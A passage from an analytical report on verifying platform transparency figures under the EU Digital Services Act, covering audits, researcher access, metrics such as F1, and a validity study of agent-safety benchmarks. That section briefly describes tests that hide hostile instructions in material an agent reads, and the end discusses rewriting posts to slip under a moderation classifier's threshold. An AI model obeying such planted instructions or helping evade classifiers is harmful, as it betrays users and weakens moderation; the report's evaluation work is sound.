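In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked whether the numbers in Instagram's first four reports under the Act added up within each report, matched other records, and were comparable from one report to the next.

In the first report, the named categories account for only 4.9 million of 76.3 million removals, and the rest are "other violations". The second report added a category for spam, which made up 80 percent of that report's removals, so most of the "other violations" in the first were probably spam too. The first report's total is therefore probably a poor measure of serious harm.

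The total fell by 91 percent over the four reports, to 6.8 million, and Instagram did not explain why. Hate speech removals hardly changed over the first three reports and then halved in the fourth. The company also merged and renamed categories, which makes it hard to track a single type of harm across the reports.

The comparison with the database is more ambiguous than it first looks.

| Period | Account terminations in the report | In the database | Database compared with report |
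|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Report 2 | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | −41% |
| Report 3 | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | −30% |
| Report 4 | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | +28% |

Over the last two periods combined, the two sources differ by less than 0.5 percent. This could be because millions of terminations from the third period reached the database late, in the fourth. It could also be a coincidence, and the gap of 6.3 million in the second period remains unexplained. A researcher who checks only one period could easily mistake a delay for missing data.

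Sekwenz and colleagues also found that Instagram and TikTok measured their classifiers' accuracy differently. Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4 percent, and TikTok reported an error rate of 1.4 percent. An overturn rate presumably depends on which decisions someone re-examined, so outsiders can't tell from these figures which platform's classifiers made fewer mistakes.

### What the statutory auditors tested

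Article 37 of the Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. Each company commissions the audit and, as Google (2025) notes, pays for it. According to *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), the Act prohibits conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to standards that the profession has developed over decades, while platform auditors have no comparable benchmarks.

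The accounting firm BDO audited X for the period from August 2024 to June 2025 and listed its tests for each duty. To check the duty to publish accuracy indicators by language, BDO asked X about them and confirmed that they appeared in the published report. For the broader reporting duty in Article 15, BDO listed one inquiry and ten inspections of X's website or report. None of these eleven steps mentions the accuracy indicators. The steps for the two duties did not include recalculating any figure from X's data or checking whether a classifier's decision was correct. BDO reached a positive conclusion on both duties.

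BDO arguably tested what the law requires, since Article 42 requires platforms to publish the indicators but sets no minimum accuracy. The audit still gives a regulator no reason to believe the numbers. BDO's overall opinion was negative, but for a different reason. The European Commission was already investigating X under ten provisions, and BDO lacked enough evidence to reach conclusions on them.

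X was also responsible for interpreting its duties and developing benchmarks where needed. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms defined benchmarks themselves in the first round of audits too. Such benchmarks can make an audit meaningless. If a platform defined accuracy as the share of automated removals that nobody appealed, an auditor could confirm a figure of 99 percent without learning how many removals were wrong.

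Some auditors went further than BDO. Zornetta reviewed the first audits of 19 services and found that most auditors had checked samples of the published figures against internal data. The auditors of Zalando, an online fashion retailer, applied the company's own methods to its data and got different numbers from those published. LinkedIn's auditors could not reach a conclusion because the company had no documented inventory of the systems that produced its report. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, faulted the platform for leaving out the error rates of its automated systems.

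Few of these auditors systematically compared the reports with the database. FTI found that X fully complied with its duty to submit entries, even though X had reported 19,828 automated actions under its terms of service and marked none of its database entries as automated.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 audits from the second round. KPMG sells such audits, so it benefits if they look useful. The share of negative conclusions on Article 15 reporting fell from about 31 to 22 percent, and the share on the duty that includes accuracy by language fell from 31 to 14 percent. Auditors still found reports that lacked accuracy metrics or language breakdowns, or that did not match the company's own data.

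Tallies of audit conclusions also have measurement problems. Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. This may be partly because its second auditor gave one opinion per article of the Act, and KPMG then applied that opinion to every duty in the article.

### Researcher access

Under Article 40, outsiders may be able to examine the content itself. Researchers can apply for platform data if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and will study systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. They have to explain which data they need and how they will store it. If a regulator approves the application, the platform may send them the data or, if the data is sensitive, let them work with it in a secure environment.

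A platform has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a data request. It can do so if it doesn't have the data, or if giving access to it would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.

Access has been difficult. Tessa and colleagues described request forms that were hard to find, restrictive criteria, slow and vague answers, and poorly documented data. The Commission has since adopted detailed rules on access, which may have helped. KPMG found no negative conclusions on Article 40 in the second round of audits but noted that auditors had done limited testing. At X, BDO found no requests to examine under several of the access provisions and concluded "positive with comments" because X had a procedure in place. The Commission was meanwhile investigating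 X under another part of the same article.

Tessa and colleagues propose using Article 40 to verify the database. Researchers would obtain the moderated content, have AI tools sort it by type of violation, reconstruct the entries that the platform should have sent, and compare them with the entries it did send. This would be a stronger test than comparing totals, but it can't reveal what the platform missed because it starts from content that the platform acted on.

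The researchers' AI tools also make mistakes. If a platform categorised 100,000 removals correctly and the researchers' classifier is right 90 percent of the time, the check would produce 10,000 discrepancies, all caused by the classifier's errors.

### A validity audit of agent-safety tests

Researchers need less help from the company to test an AI model that anyone can pay to use. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide hostile instructions in material that the agent reads, and AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks to carry out. The researchers ran the official tests on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

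R-Judge is the closest of the four to a test of a safety classifier. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1. Its precision equals π, the share of test items that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, which gives the program an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell unsafe records from safe ones to some degree.

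OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97 percent of the safe records, the best result of any model, but its F1 was only 0.702 because it missed almost half of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, directly counts safe records that a classifier correctly passes, which F1 does not. On this measure, o3-mini scores 0.76 and the "always unsafe" program scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

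F1 also depends heavily on the mix of items in the test. The table compares the program with the million-reply classifier, which has 80 percent recall and 99.5 percent specificity.

| Share of harmful items | F1, always "unsafe" | F1, million-reply classifier |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2% | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On a test set that is 90 percent harmful, a program that flags everything gets a higher F1 score than a fairly good classifier. A supplier's advertised F1 of 0.89 could come from the classifier that overstated the chatbot's harm rate more than threefold.

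The audit also illustrates other kinds of validity evidence. The three benchmarks that most models completed ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but recognised only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent agent can score well.

Agreement was better between two tests that measured similar behaviour. After an adjustment for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, though the 95 percent interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

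Wang and colleagues checked separation by testing whether the safety scores were related to success at ordinary customer-service tasks. They found no clear relation after the same adjustment. But the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so it can't rule out a moderate correlation. None of the tests measured harm to real users.

A comparison of only a few companies can show a strong correlation by chance. In an early result from the study, based on seven models, those that were better at recognising safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Trujillo and colleagues had only eight platforms, so a regulator who ranked them by harm rate and by user complaints could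 easily find such a correlation.

### Measuring a product from outside

Outsiders can also estimate a harm rate for a deployed product if its outputs are public, as an image generator's might be on a social network. Their estimates need the same scrutiny as a vendor's.

Suppose a campaign group collects 20,000 random images from a generator's public posts in one month and runs a classifier that looks for sexualized pictures. The group tested the classifier on a set in which half the images were sexualized, and found a recall and specificity of 95 percent each, for an F1 of 0.95. If 2 percent of the public images are sexualized, the classifier will flag about 6.8 percent. If users posted 5 million images that month, the group would report 340,000 sexualized images when there were 100,000.

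The group can fix most of this by having two people review the roughly 1,360 images that the classifier flags out of 20,000, which would take a day or so. They would find that 380 are sexualized, a rate of 1.9 percent of all the images. This count would leave out only about 20 sexualized images that the classifier didn't flag. The group could estimate that number by also checking a sample of the unflagged images.

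Reviewing the flags leaves other problems unsolved. Public posts exclude images that users kept private or that the platform had already deleted. The label "sexualized" may cover a lawful swimwear advertisement, while the law may depend on whether the person pictured consented, which the image doesn't show. Like companies, which benefit from a low number, campaign groups have a stake in the result because a high number gets them more attention.

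An outside estimate is valuable mainly because someone else chose the definition, sample and classifier. If a company reports a harm rate of 0.1 percent and an outside group finds 1.9 percent for the same posts, the two can compare the images they disagree on. They may find that the company's classifier misses a type of image, or that the group counts images the law allows.

Private chatbot conversations are much harder to sample. Researchers can send their own prompts to the finished product, which tests its filters as well as the model. But they choose the prompts, so the results don't describe ordinary use.

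### A minimum disclosure

Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, a report by two European civil society groups, calls on platforms to disclose measurable indicators so that outsiders can verify whether their safety measures work. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full table of correct and incorrect verdicts instead of a single score such as F1. For a harm rate that a company offers as a compliance metric, a reasonable minimum would be:

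| What the company discloses | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The legal duty, the definition applied and the classifier categories used | Which parts of the duty the number leaves out |
| The population, unit, period and exclusions | Whose experience the rate describes |
| The classifier's version and threshold, and any use of it as a filter or in training | Whether the company is testing the classifier against itself |
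| The numbers of items and flags | Whether the rate follows from the counts |
| Human labels for random samples of flagged and unflagged items, as counts by language | Precision, recall and the corrected rate |
| The labelling instructions, the labellers' qualifications and how often they disagreed | How far to trust the reference labels |
| Changes since the last report, with results from both versions | Whether a trend is real |
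| Who audited the figure, which parts they recalculated and who paid them | What the audit covered |

The human labels help outsiders most. Suppose the chatbot company reports that lawyers checked 1,240 flagged replies and found 300 breaches, and checked 8,760 unflagged replies and found 4. If the company also reports totals of 6,590 flagged and 993,410 unflagged replies, anyone can estimate that there were about 1,594 breaches among the flagged replies and 454 among the unflagged ones. That gives a harm rate of about 0.2 percent and a recall of about 78 percent. Readers can also see from the reported counts that the recall figure is uncertain, because the lawyers found only four breaches in the unflagged sample.

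Trujillo and colleagues also propose having software validate reports before publication. The software could record a cryptographic hash of each report, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. These checks would catch formatting errors and undisclosed edits, but not wrong labels.

Privacy is a weak reason to withhold a table of verdict counts, because the table contains no messages. If a language has only a few harmful posts, though, even a count could point to a particular person, so the company may need to combine counts from several reporting periods. The labelled replies themselves may describe a user's illness or a victim's abuse, so only auditors and approved researchers should see them, in a secure environment.

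Trade secrets justify withholding some details, such as a classifier's training data or design, which a rival might learn from. A rival would learn very little from the number of breaches that lawyers found in a sample. Disclosing poor recall may embarrass a vendor and drive away customers, but a regulator can't interpret the harm rate without knowing the recall. The vendor could send the confidential details to the regulator separately.

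The risk of helping people evade the classifier deserves the most weight. They learn little from an overall recall of 80 percent, but if they read that the classifier misses most insults spelled with numerals, they know how to avoid detection. Companies could give such details to the regulator at once and publish them after fixing the weakness. Whether to publish recall by language is harder to decide, because abusers could exploit a low figure for Maltese, but Maltese speakers could also use it to demand better protection.

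Anyone who knows a classifier's exact threshold and can run the classifier can rewrite a post until it scores just below the threshold. A company can reduce this risk by using one classifier for moderation and another for reporting. It can then publish the reporting threshold, because a post that scores below it still has to get past the moderation classifier.
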